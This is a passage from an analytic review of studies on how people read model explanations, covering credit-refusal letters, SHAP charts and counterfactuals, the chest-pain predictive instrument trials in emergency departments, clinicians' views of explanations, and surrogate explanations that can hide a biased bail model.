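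The FCA's experiment has other limits. It had one scenario for each type of error, so anything peculiar about the £280,000 earner with a £2,000 credit limit affects the result for that type. Belton and colleagues also counted a refusal as wrong when it didn't match their prediction of missed payments. Participants who thought a lender could reasonably refuse someone with a recent debt collection, whatever their income, were therefore marked wrong. Real applicants also want the card, so they probably challenge more refusals than participants paid for correct answers.

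### What an explanation leaves unsaid

People who answer a question about income from a table that doesn't mention income are reading more into the explanation than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023, journal version 2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues measured how often people do this. Their study was about health, not credit, but half of the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, including its weights.

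The 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, read about models that classified people as being at high or low risk of a chronic disease. The models drew on seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For 101 participants the model was a logistic regression, and for 99 it was a decision tree. Everyone saw four displays in random order, each about a different patient and disease:

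- the model itself, which for logistic regression meant the equation and a table of weights
- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a map of how one patient's prediction would change with two of the features
- a counterfactual, which named the smallest change that would have reversed one patient's prediction

Each display came with two statements, which participants could call true, false or impossible to infer. The display gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the most important factor, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk. For logistic regression, the length of each bar came from the absolute size of the weight, so the chart didn't show whether the weight was positive or negative.

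| Display | Correct when the display settled it | Correct when the display left it open |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |
| Importance bars | 68% | about 20% |
| Map of two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |

(The text of the paper gives only the 39% in the last column. The other three figures follow from the weights of the paper's own logistic regression, in the way described earlier for Alice and Bob.)

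When the right answer was "cannot infer", people were right less than a third of the time on three of the four displays, which is worse than guessing among the three answers. On average, they chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times in eight, although it was right four times. People who correctly answered more of the questions that could be answered from a display were no better at recognising those that couldn't.

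Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy are also the most misleading. People rated the bars and the map as easier to understand than the counterfactual and scored better with them, but more people drew unfounded conclusions from them. Confusion may explain part of this difference. Someone who can't make sense of a display may answer "cannot infer", and on the open statements she will be right by accident. By the estimates above, people gave that answer to about 27% of the open statements and 19% of the settled ones, which doesn't suggest that they were good at telling the two apart. But people with low confidence chose it only slightly more often than average, which counts against this explanation. The statements also differed between displays, so some may have been more tempting than others.

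When the display contained the answer, people who judged a statement correctly were more confident than people who got it wrong. On statements about the bar chart and the model itself that the display left open, people who drew an unfounded conclusion were more confident than those who recognized that they didn't have enough information. An applicant may therefore feel certain about what her chart means because she has missed its limits.

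Readers can draw a correct conclusion that a chart doesn't support. Somebody who believes that a higher BMI raises the predicted risk is probably right about most such models, even though an unsigned bar chart doesn't show the direction of the effect. Such assumptions become a problem when a weight has an unexpected sign. In the earlier formula for flat prices, the weight for rooms was negative, but a reader with an unsigned chart would assume it was positive.

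People recognised open statements somewhat more often when the display came from the logistic regression than from the tree, with odds about 1.4 times as high. Xuan and colleagues suggest that trees look simpler than they are. The difference is weak evidence in favour of linear models, because the p-value was not far below 0.05 and the statements about the two models were not identical.

### A negative bar read as advice

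Credit applicants are most tempted to draw unfounded conclusions about what to do next. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards and had no training in machine learning. The participants considered the case of Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit and needed 50 points out of 100, but an AI had given him 31. The AI was a neural network with six features, so the charts showed attributions because there were no regression weights to show.

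One chart was a SHAP bar chart of Alex's score. All nine people could tell which features had the biggest effect and whether that effect was positive or negative. Four of them also used the bars to predict what would happen if a feature's value went up, which the chart doesn't show. One reasoned that three features had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

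In the worked credit score, missed payments contributed −22.5 to the applicant's score and credit use contributed −3, both because her values were higher than average. If she misread the negative signs as advice to raise these features, she would miss more payments and borrow closer to her limit. A contribution can be negative because a helpful feature is low or because a harmful feature is high, and the bar looks the same in both cases.

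With a linear model, a lender can show applicants the direction of each factor's effect by printing the weights in an extra column. The sign of each weight gives that direction for every applicant, whatever the factor's starting value.

An extra column can't do this for a neural network, because increasing a feature can raise the score over one range and lower it over another. Suppose the network gives the best scores to people who have had about five loans, and lower scores to people with fewer or more. An applicant with no loans and an applicant with twelve could both get a contribution of −4 for this feature, even though more loans would raise the first applicant's score and lower the second's. They would need a curve showing how the score changes with the number of loans.

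The people interviewed also misread such curves. All nine took a steep curve to mean that the feature had mattered a lot for Alex's current score. But a curve can be steep far from Alex's value, and even a steep slope at his value doesn't measure how much the feature moved his score away from the average. The counterfactual showed the smallest changes that would bring Alex's score to 50, and seven of the nine assumed that the features to be changed had counted most.

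Giving people all three charts together didn't reliably correct these mistakes, although the charts contained every answer. People tended to pick the chart they liked and use it for every question. When another chart seemed consistent with their reading of the first, they took this as proof that the reading was correct. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate chart didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. One man kept insisting that the curves showed importance after the chatbot had shown him the bars, because its replies didn't explain what was wrong with his reading.

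### Correcting the misreading

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that compares each question with a written description of what the current chart can and can't show. If the chart can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and then produces a chart that can. They tested it on 316 people, about half of whom saw SHAP bars while the rest saw curves.

Some participants saw only the chart with a short note on what it showed. Others also used a limited chatbot. When a question couldn't be answered from the chart, this chatbot explained why but offered no alternative. The rest used the full chatbot. The people with chatbots practised on two applicants and had to ask several questions about each. Everybody then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. Four could be answered from the chart, and for the other six the right answer was "cannot tell from this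 explanation".

| Chart and help during practice | Correct when the chart settled it | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP bars, no chatbot | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| SHAP bars, limited chatbot | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| SHAP bars, full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% |
| Curves, no chatbot | about 76% | 16.4% |
| Curves, limited chatbot | about 72% | 34.3% |
| Curves, full chatbot | about 89% | 60.6% |

(The approximate figures follow from the overall scores in the paper. For the SHAP bars, the paper's overall scores of 49.3% without a chatbot and 76.0% with the full one don't match its own breakdown, which gives about 44% and 72%.)

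The improvement is large, but it may not show that the chatbot taught people to read charts, because they had practised nearly the same questions as those on the test. The chatbot's introduction suggested asking, for example, whether the chart described only this applicant or many others, and whether a better on-time payment rate would raise the score. The test also had only five types of question, so people could do well by remembering that a SHAP chart can answer questions about ranking and current effect, but not the other three types. The group without a chatbot had no such practice and spent about six minutes less on the study.

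People with the full chatbot scored higher on the questions that the chart did settle, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" more often. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer than the comparison with no chatbot, because both groups saw the same suggested questions. People with the full version scored 16 points higher than those with the other version when shown SHAP bars, and 26 points higher when shown curves. Apparently it helps people to see where the answer is, as well as to learn that the chart doesn't contain it.

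A sentence under the chart might do the same job as the chatbot. The note in the study described only what the chart showed. Adding "This chart does not tell you whether to raise or lower anything" would be much cheaper than a chatbot, and would avoid errors like the chatbot's choice of the wrong tool for 17 of 100 questions that the researchers checked. Xuan and colleagues argue that listing every limit in advance would overwhelm people. That seems right, but people misread the chart as advice often and predictably enough to justify a sentence about that limit. In the study's conversation records, questions about what the applicant should do were the most common type that the SHAP chart couldn't answer.

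People may not enjoy learning about these limits. Those who used the limited chatbot with SHAP bars understood the chart better than people who had no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. In the FCA's experiment, people's satisfaction with the amount of information also poorly predicted their performance. A lender that chose its letters by customer satisfaction would tend to choose letters that help customers less.

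### Reasons and changes

The American rule and the European court's suggestion lead to different letters. Suppose the pass mark in the worked credit score is −4, so the applicant with −5 points just misses it. Under the American rule, her letter would give the missed payments as the principal reason for refusal. Under the court's suggestion, it could instead give the smallest change that would get her accepted, which is using 46% of her credit limit rather than 50%. That change adds 1.2 points.

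A letter that gives the principal reason, her missed payments, is accurate, but the applicant can do little except wait until they are too old to count. She could act this month on a letter that gives the smallest change needed for approval, which is also accurate. But if she reads it the way most of the interviewees read Alex's counterfactual, she will wrongly believe that credit use was her main problem. Printing both the reason and the change would prevent that mistake in this case.

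She couldn't tell from either statement whether the lender had counted one missed payment too many or left out something in her favour. To check, she needs the data the lender holds on her, including the facts it didn't use. The FCA didn't combine its full list of data with importance labels or a decision rule in its experiment, and Xuan and colleagues didn't ask anyone to challenge a decision. It is still unknown whether applicants would catch more errors with a letter that contained all of this information, or would just find more reasons to agree with the lender.

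## Clinicians given risk scores and their contributing factors

The experiments described so far used imagined applicants, apartments and reviews. Doctors have used logistic regressions with real patients since at least the 1980s, and several hospital trials recorded what the doctors did. The best-studied case is chest pain, which can be a sign of acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood in the heart muscle that includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Hagen (1997) notes in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* that more than half of the people admitted to American hospitals with chest pain turn out not to have acute cardiac ischaemia. Many of these patients still occupy a bed in a coronary care unit, an intensive care ward for the heart.

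In some trials, doctors who saw a calculated probability admitted fewer of these patients. In another, admissions fell after doctors heard a talk about the formula, and seeing its probabilities made no further difference.

### From seven findings to a probability

Pozen and colleagues' Heart Disease Predictive Instrument is a logistic regression on seven yes-no findings, the strongest predictors among 57 candidates. Green and Smith print the formula in *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools* (1988) as 1 / (1 + e^X), where X is −7.5698 plus the weighted findings. The weights run from 0.4187 for an earlier heart attack to 1.1278 for a change in the T wave, one part of the electrocardiogram (ECG).

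A doctor who knew only the weights could easily go wrong. If she entered 1 for each finding that was present and 0 for each that was absent, a patient with no findings at all would get a probability of 99.9%. The formula in fact uses 1 for "present" and 2 for "absent", as Medical Algorithms' *Revised instrument of Pozen et al* explains, and a higher X means a lower risk. In the more usual coding, the same model is

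log-odds of ischaemia = −3.17 + 1.00 (pain in the chest or left arm) + 0.71 (this pain is the main complaint) + 0.42 (earlier heart attack) + 0.51 (has used nitroglycerin for chest pain) + 1.13 (T wave change) + ST term

The ST segment is another part of the ECG. Its term is 0.83 if the segment is abnormally straight, and 1.60 if it is at least a millimetre too high or too low. (The larger figure is the sum of two of the original weights, because a raised or lowered segment counts as both ST findings.)

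For a patient whose main complaint is chest pain and who has no other findings, the sum is −3.17 + 1.00 + 0.71 = −1.46, which gives a probability of 19%. If the patient also has a T wave change, the sum rises to −0.33 and the probability to 42%.

Doctors didn't have to calculate any of this. In the original studies a research assistant did it on a programmable calculator, and later users had a pocket card with 54 probabilities, one for each combination of findings it distinguished. These are some of the entries for patients with no earlier heart attack and no history of using nitroglycerin:

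| | No ECG change | T wave change | ST raised or lowered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain is the main complaint | 19% | 42% | 54% | 78% |
| Chest pain, but another main complaint | 10% | 26% | 36% | 64% |
| No chest pain | 4% | 12% | 17% | 39% |

The card avoids the main difficulty with logistic weights. A T wave change adds 1.13 to every patient's log-odds, but it raises the risk by 23 percentage points in the top row and 8 in the bottom row. A doctor can see this by comparing two entries, without knowing that the model has weights.

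The card also warned that some patients, most notably diabetics, can have ischaemia with few or none of the listed signs. The formula leaves this out, so the doctor has to consider it separately. Green and Smith applied the instrument to the records of 108 patients at a rural hospital in Michigan. Of the 40 patients with a probability of 50% or more, 17 had a heart attack. Of the 68 with a lower probability, seven had one, including two diabetics who felt no pain.

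### Trials in emergency departments

In a trial in several hospitals, published in 1984, Pozen and colleagues gave emergency doctors the instrument's calculated probability during an experimental period but not during a control period. Among patients who turned out not to have ischaemia, coronary care admissions fell by 30%. According to Medical Algorithms, missed diagnoses did not increase. But an emergency doctor pointed out in a letter, *Predictive Instrument to Improve Coronary-Care-Unit Admission Practices* (1984), that the rate of missed diagnoses was 2.5% in the control period and 3.3% in the experimental period. The difference may be due to chance, but missing a heart attack is much worse than keeping a patient in hospital overnight unnecessarily.

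Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, calculate that the 30% fall meant a different decision for only one in 16 patients who came in with chest pain. They also tested the instrument at a community hospital in Pittsburgh, randomly assigning 58 patients to a worksheet with or without the table of probabilities. Among the 16 patients sent to the intermediate care unit, the share who did not have ischaemia was 71% without the table and zero with it. In the coronary care unit the share was higher with the table (45% against 18%), though with 22 patients that difference could easily be chance.

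Corey and Merenstein then dropped the consent forms and let doctors use the instrument whenever they liked. It took 30 to 60 seconds to use, but the doctors used it for only two of 71 eligible patients. In interviews, the six doctors who had used it most all said it gave them no new information, and none wanted to keep it. Some had stopped trusting it after seeing that an old, harmless abnormality on the ECG could produce the same probability as an obvious heart attack.

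Selker and colleagues worked around this reluctance by having the ECG machine print the probability automatically. Their trial, *Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998), covered 10,689 patients in ten American emergency departments and used a later version of the logistic regression. The machine printed the probability on only some patients' ECGs. The table gives the main changes. Telemetry means a bed outside intensive care with remote heart monitoring, and residents are doctors in specialist training.

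| Patients | Sent to | Not printed | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ischaemia, hospitals with large coronary units and small telemetry units | Coronary care | 15% | 12% |
| | Home | 49% | 52% |
| Seen by unsupervised residents, all hospitals | Coronary care | 14% | 10% |
| | Telemetry | 39% | 31% |
| | Home | 45% | 56% |
| Stable angina, hospitals with large coronary units | Coronary care | 26% | 13% |
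| Stable angina, hospitals with large telemetry units | Telemetry | 68% | 59% |
| | Home | 10% | 21% |

Reassuringly, doctors sent 96% of patients who had a heart attack or unstable angina to a monitored unit, with or without the printed probability. The benefits are less certain, because they come from particular groups of patients and hospitals, and the first result in the table could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The clearest effect was among unsupervised residents (p = 0.008), who presumably had the most to learn from the probability.

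In a review for the US government, *Evaluation of Technologies for Identifying Acute Cardiac Ischemia in Emergency Departments*, Lau, Ioannidis and Balk (2001) judged that wider use of the instrument could improve these decisions considerably. They also describe a trial in which a rival aid based on a decision tree made no difference to admissions, length of stay or estimated costs. The trial's researchers had deliberately kept their intervention "low-intensity" and "nonintrusive".

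### A card handed out on alternate weeks

In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) expected to show that the pocket card reduced coronary care admissions. They ran the trial on the family medicine service of the Michigan hospital that Green and Smith had studied. An emergency doctor usually decided whether a patient needed to stay in hospital. The senior resident, with a supervisor's approval, then chose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary bed with telemetry.

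For a year from July 1988, the researchers gave residents the card in alternate weeks. Residents sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to coronary care in weeks with the card and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without it. After adjusting for age, sex and the instrument's score, the odds ratio was 1.05, so the card apparently had no effect on these decisions.

Green and Mehr then noticed that both figures were far below the hospital's old rate, and collected records from before and after the trial.

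| Period | Patients | Sent to coronary care | Had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 to September 1985 | 108 | 90% | 22% |
| January to June 1988, before the cards | 50 | 56% | 24% |
| July 1988 to June 1989, cards on alternate weeks | 89 | 54% | 17% |
| July to December 1989, after the cards | 45 | 64% | 18% |

Admissions to coronary care had already fallen before anyone received a card. The odds ratio for the first six months of 1988 against the earliest period was 0.165, which a reader who confused odds with probabilities would take for a fall of more than 80%. The residents had become more selective without becoming noticeably worse at spotting heart attacks. In the earliest period, they sent at least 73 of the 84 patients without a heart attack to coronary care. During the trial year, they sent fewer than half of the patients without a heart attack, and 13 of the 15 patients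 with one were in the unit from the start.

Green had described the instrument at a departmental conference in November 1987, two months before the second period began. Doctors often attend to findings that seem informative but don't predict ischaemia. Green and Mehr suggest that once the residents had learned from the instrument which seven findings to look at, they didn't need the probabilities.

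Interviews with the residents support this. After their time on the service, they couldn't recall the probabilities on the card but could accurately name the findings, even several months later. As further evidence, Green and Mehr tested two rules that a doctor could apply from memory. Under the first, a patient goes to coronary care if more than two findings are present. Under the second, a patient goes there if the ST segment has changed, or if chest pain is the main complaint and at least one other finding is present. On the hospital's own patients, both rules and the residents did about as well as the full logistic regression.

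The counting rule gives every finding the same weight, so it sometimes puts patients in the wrong order. A patient with chest pain as a lesser complaint, an earlier heart attack and a history of nitroglycerin use has three findings and goes to coronary care, although the card gives a probability of 22%. A patient with the same lesser pain and a T wave change has two findings and doesn't go, although the card gives 26%. Errors of that size hardly matter for this decision. If the rule performs as well elsewhere, most of the instrument's value comes from the choice of findings, and a doctor who forgets the weights loses little.

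### What else could have changed the residents' decisions

The residents could have decided well from a list of findings, but that doesn't show that they did, because at least two other things could have influenced them. First, Green presented his review of past admissions at the conference along with the instrument, so the residents also learned that their service sent nearly everyone to coronary care and that fewer than a quarter of those patients had heart attacks. A doctor who hears this may simply raise her threshold for admission, using the same findings as before. Second, colleagues often questioned unnecessary admissions at later conferences.

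In an editorial published with the study, Hagen emphasises this second part. He cites research showing that lectures alone rarely change what doctors do, whereas feedback and reminders often help, and describes the discussions in Michigan as "gentle but apparently powerful". Green and Mehr reply in their paper that nobody formally reviewed the admissions and that doubtful ones had no consequences. Still, a resident who expects colleagues to ask why a patient went to coronary care has a reason to decide more carefully, and Green and Mehr concede that they can't completely exclude such an effect.

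The residents may also have learned from the probabilities at the conference instead of from the card. In *How did the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument reduce unnecessary coronary* (1988), 86 physicians estimated the probability of ischaemia in three cases. Their average estimates were close to the instrument's for the medium-risk case (54% against 58%) and the high-risk case (82% against 78%), but much higher for the low-risk case (46% against 19%). Physicians considered keeping a patient out of coronary care only when they put the probability at roughly 10% to 30%, so the instrument could reduce admissions by lowering inflated estimates into that range.

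A resident who hears once that plain chest pain means a risk of about one in five can forget the exact number and still remember that the risk is low. The interviews don't rule this out, because they tested recall of the numbers on the card. It's also unsurprising that people remember seven findings better than 54 percentages.

Green and Mehr also have no data between September 1985 and January 1988, so admissions could have fallen at any time in those 27 months, including long before the conference. (Green and Smith's paper gives two sets of dates for the early patients, and if the later set is right, the gap was about 18 months.) Many of the residents had also changed by the end of the gap. Green and Mehr's best argument against a general trend is that private doctors at the same hospital kept sending patients to coronary care at about the old rate. That makes a change in hospital policy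 unlikely, but the family medicine department could have changed its habits for its own reasons.

Finally, the trial was too small to show that the card had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.36 to 3.0. Given the 53% in weeks without the card, this is compatible with about 29% to 77% in weeks with it. Selker and colleagues needed thousands of patients to detect changes of a few percentage points, while Green and Mehr had 89. Green and Mehr also don't explain why those patients were split 30 and 59 between the two kinds of week, which would be very unlikely if equal numbers arrived in both.

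The two trials suggest that a printed probability can change decisions, at least among unsupervised residents, and that doctors may not need one if they have already been taught the same information. It is unclear whether the useful lesson in Michigan was the list of findings, the low risk of typical patients or the department's own record. Researchers could test this by giving some hospitals the list without probabilities, others the probabilities for typical patients, and others only their own admission rates.

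Later accounts overstate the Michigan study's results. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, write that the two researchers developed and implemented a three-question decision tree to replace the instrument, and that it beat both the instrument and the doctors. But the residents in the trial never received a tree, and the article cited for the tree's accuracy contains only the comparison described above, made afterwards from patients' records, in which the simple rules did about as well as the instrument.

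### Clinicians' opinions of explanations

Most newer studies ask clinicians what they think of a model's explanation instead of recording what they do with patients. These studies also use models that are harder to read than the chest-pain formula, so the explanation is usually separate from the model.

For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 nurses, doctors and other clinicians about a warning system in use at two American hospitals. The system marks each patient with a green, yellow or red circle to show their risk of getting seriously worse. Clicking the circle shows five groups of factors and how much each contributed. Clinicians wanted to see these factors to decide whether to believe the colour, but they also judged the system by whether it agreed with them. One nurse said she would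 trust the system less if it showed a green circle for a patient she was worried about.

This is a reasonable way to check a new tool, but it means that people trust a score most when it matches what they already think. In this system, some agreement is expected because nurses' own concern affects the score. The model uses their records, including how often they write notes and measure vital signs, because nurses do both more often when they are worried. The same nurse said she could use a red circle as evidence that a patient needed treatment. If her own worried notes had helped to turn it red, it would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

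Schwartz and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Diprose and colleagues (2020), who showed physicians a hypothetical risk calculator with different explanations. Physicians who understood the calculator's logic and felt able to explain it were more likely to trust it than those who didn't understand it. Better explanations may produce trust, but physicians who are already well disposed to a calculator may also be more ready to say that it makes sense.

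In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems assessed explanations of a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Clinicians who trusted such models more at the start reported understanding the explanations better, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of trust.

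The model was a neural network that used 55 features measured repeatedly over a hospital stay. Participants saw five invented patients, based on real ones, and were told that the model rated each as high risk. For each patient, they ranked the five features they thought best indicated the risk. They then saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual and a rule in random order, and could change their ranking after each. The counterfactual showed what would have moved the patient out of the highest-risk 5%, and the rule listed a few conditions that would almost always keep the patient in that group.

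After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with statements about it from −2 to +2. The first three rows of the table give the average ratings, and the last row gives the average number of features whose ranking participants changed.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
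| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant but small. An average of 0.54 is about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat", and only 0.17 above the average for the counterfactual. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, attributions still ranked first, but the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

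Brown and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of their understanding. They didn't ask participants to predict the model's output or identify what an explanation didn't tell them. The attribution chart would have suited such questions. In one example, it showed that a patient's oxygen supply had raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average measurement did. A clinician can tell from this that oxygen mattered, but not how many percentage points it added to the patient's risk.

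The change in rankings is the study's closest measure of a decision, but it favours attributions, because participants ranked features by importance and an attribution lists how much each feature mattered to the model. The other two explanations answer different questions. Brown and colleagues write that explanations can improve clinicians' decisions by highlighting important features. Their results show that clinicians sometimes adopted the model's ranking of features, but nobody knows whether the new rankings were better. Participants also didn't have to judge a wrong prediction, since the model classified all five patients as high-risk and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk.

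Jacobs and colleagues (2021) compared rules with attributions as explanations for clinicians choosing antidepressants with the help of recommendations that could be wrong. The recommendations didn't come from an actual model. Brown and colleagues cite the study as evidence that explanations can lead to poorer decisions when the prediction is incorrect, and so advise caution. But they also recommend attributions as the main form of explanation, based on another study that couldn't detect this harm.

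The clinicians' ratings probably apply to linear models better than the explanations themselves do. A chart of contributions from a logistic regression would look much like the one they preferred, and 30 of the 39 wanted to see only the few most important features, which suits a short formula. But the contributions in a logistic regression are terms of the model itself, whereas the attributions in this study, made with integrated gradients, only summarise a neural network.

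### Preferences and decisions

Clinicians' opinions would have poorly predicted the results of the chest-pain trials. The six doctors in Pittsburgh said they learned nothing new from the instrument. But the physicians in the 1988 study estimated the risk in the low-risk case at more than twice the calculated figure, so doctors can learn from an instrument even when they feel they already know what it shows. A doctor may also never notice the benefit if their decision changes for only one in 16 patients.

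None of those trials showed doctors a chart of contributions. Selker and colleagues added a probability to the ECG, and the Michigan residents heard a talk, with or without a card. Brown and colleagues found that physicians, unlike nurses, considered explanations more important after using them, and suggest that this is because physicians make more of the diagnostic and treatment decisions. This makes it more important to test how explanations affect those decisions. A hospital could use Selker and colleagues' design to show doctors the risk alone for some patients and the risk with its contributing factors for others, then compare how many patients in each group the doctors moved to intensive care and how many of those patients needed it.

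## Explanations that mislead people into trusting a model

A surrogate is a different model from the one it is used to explain, and the two can agree on nearly every case for different reasons. Someone who reads a surrogate therefore learns what the surrogate uses, whereas doctors who learned the seven findings in the chest-pain formula learned what the formula itself used. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed that surrogate explanations could make most law students willing to trust a bail model that used race and gender, even though the students had said it should not use either.

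### Nine hundred matching decisions

Suppose a lender's secret model refuses every woman and accepts every man. Half of the lender's 1,000 applicants are women. 90% of the women work part-time, and 90% of the men work full-time. A consultant explains the model with a surrogate that refuses part-time workers and accepts everyone else, which matches the model's decisions for 90% of applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Model | Surrogate |
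|---|---|---|---|
| Women working part-time | 450 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Women working full-time | 50 | Refuse | Accept |
| Men working part-time | 50 | Accept | Refuse |
| Men working full-time | 450 | Accept | Accept |

The surrogate matches the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants. Researchers call this share, 90% here, the surrogate's fidelity. But the model doesn't use working hours. If a woman reads the explanation, takes a full-time job and applies again, the lender will refuse her again.

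The consultant could mislead people in the same way with weights. If he counts a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and fits a linear regression to part-time work alone, he gets

refusal = 0.1 + 0.8 × part-time

If he added gender as a second feature, the regression would fit perfectly, with a weight of 1 for being a woman and 0 for part-time work. The weight of 0.8 appears only because he left gender out.

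Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead people about a model's reasons. In their proof, an acceptable feature and a prohibited one always have the same value. The model uses only the prohibited feature, but an explanation that names only the acceptable one matches every decision. An auditor couldn't detect this from past decisions and would have to test the model on an artificial case in which the two features differ.

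Fidelity can also be high just because one decision is much more common than the other. If a lender refuses 3% of applicants, the explanation "we accept everyone" has a fidelity of 97% but is useless to anyone who was refused. Developers can also make explanation software produce misleading explanations, so an auditor can't assume that a standard tool's output is faithful.

### Law students and a biased bail model

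Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The records had 37 features and showed whether each defendant had fled or committed a new crime.

Of the 47 law students who took part, 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. In the first phase, they marked which of the 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often wanted to leave out race and gender, and to include past jail time and failures to appear in court.

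The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students most wanted. Its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants it hadn't been fitted to. They also made three explanations of the model, with fidelities of 97% to 99%. Each of the 41 students in the main test saw either the model or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

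| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups judged the same model. Since the explanations were similarly faithful to it, the large differences in trust must come mainly from which features the explanations included. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

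The groups were tiny. The percentages seem to correspond to one person out of 11, seven out of ten, one out of ten and seven out of eight, which adds up to 39 people, not 41. Even so, about two of the 21 students whose explanation showed race and gender would trust the model, compared with about 14 of the 18 whose explanation didn't, and chance would almost never produce such a gap. Lakkaraju and Bastani attribute the difference between 70% and 88% to the desired features in the third explanation, but it amounts to one or two people and could be due to chance.

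The first phase may have enlarged the main effect. Students who had recently marked race and gender as unacceptable were probably more likely to look for them, and to feel reassured when they found neither. But the researchers had also told them that the explanations were correlational, not causal. A student who took this warning seriously would have realised that a model can use race even if its explanation doesn't mention it.

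The explanations were two-level sets of if-then rules, not weights. An outer condition selected a group of defendants, and inner rules classified which members of that group were risky. The model had the same form, so the researchers could show it to one group of students.

A list of a surrogate's weights also names features, so leaving race off it would probably reassure people in the same way. But weights also have sizes and signs, and we don't know how the students would have reacted to those. An unexpected sign might have made them suspicious, although correlation between features can flip a weight's sign even when nobody is trying to mislead.

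The result doesn't extend to a linear model shown with all of its weights, because the list would include race if the model used it. A lender can still mislead people about such a model by choosing what to put in a letter. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved a smaller loan if she had also had a higher income and ten more years in her job. The lender deliberately doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she were a man. The letter is accurate, and a lender could write a similar one about a linear model.

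### A harmless-looking feature in the model itself

A faithful explanation can also hide discrimination if the model uses a feature that stands in for gender. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice this. Participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, while the other used the applicant's university and marked down applicants from women's colleges.

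Some participants saw a chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction towards "Complete" or "Late", much like the contributions in the worked credit score. The chart helped people notice that the model was unfair when one of the bars was labelled "gender", but not when it was labelled "university". In both versions, people who saw the chart agreed more with the model's biased predictions, even though the "gender" chart had helped them notice the unfairness.

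This seems to conflict with the bail experiment, where seeing race and gender destroyed trust, but a person can think a model is unfair and still accept its advice about a particular applicant. The law students in the bail experiment were judging a whole model and had no defendants to assess. Goyal and colleagues' participants judged one applicant at a time, and each chart gave them several other reasons to agree with the prediction.

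Clinicians may have similar trouble. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The biased advice alone could have caused that drop, so the figure doesn't show that the explanations lowered accuracy.

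### Invented reasons

The explanations in the bail experiment closely imitated the model's decisions. Three later experiments used explanations that had no basis in how the system worked or that gave reasons for wrong answers. None of the three experiments used a linear model, so they are mainly useful for showing when a plausible reason changes people's minds.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, played 80 people short clips of ten old Eurovision songs and asked whether each song had come first or last. Participants then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The AI was fake, and the researchers set its predictions so that half were right and about half contradicted each participant's answers. For 40 participants, each prediction came with an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

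Seven people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten people without them. On average, both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The abstract's statement that fewer people followed the AI when it gave explanations is true of this sample, but the difference isn't statistically significant. By a standard calculation, the odds ratio for switching at least once could be from about 0.2 to 1.9. So the explanations might have made people much less likely to take the AI's advice, or considerably more likely.

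People who saw explanations also gave the AI slightly higher trust ratings (−0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), though only 31 people answered those questions. Some explanations included praise for a song's tempo or the singer's delivery. Participants knew that the AI's only inputs were the artist's name, the country and the lyrics, but none pointed out that it had no access to the tempo or delivery.

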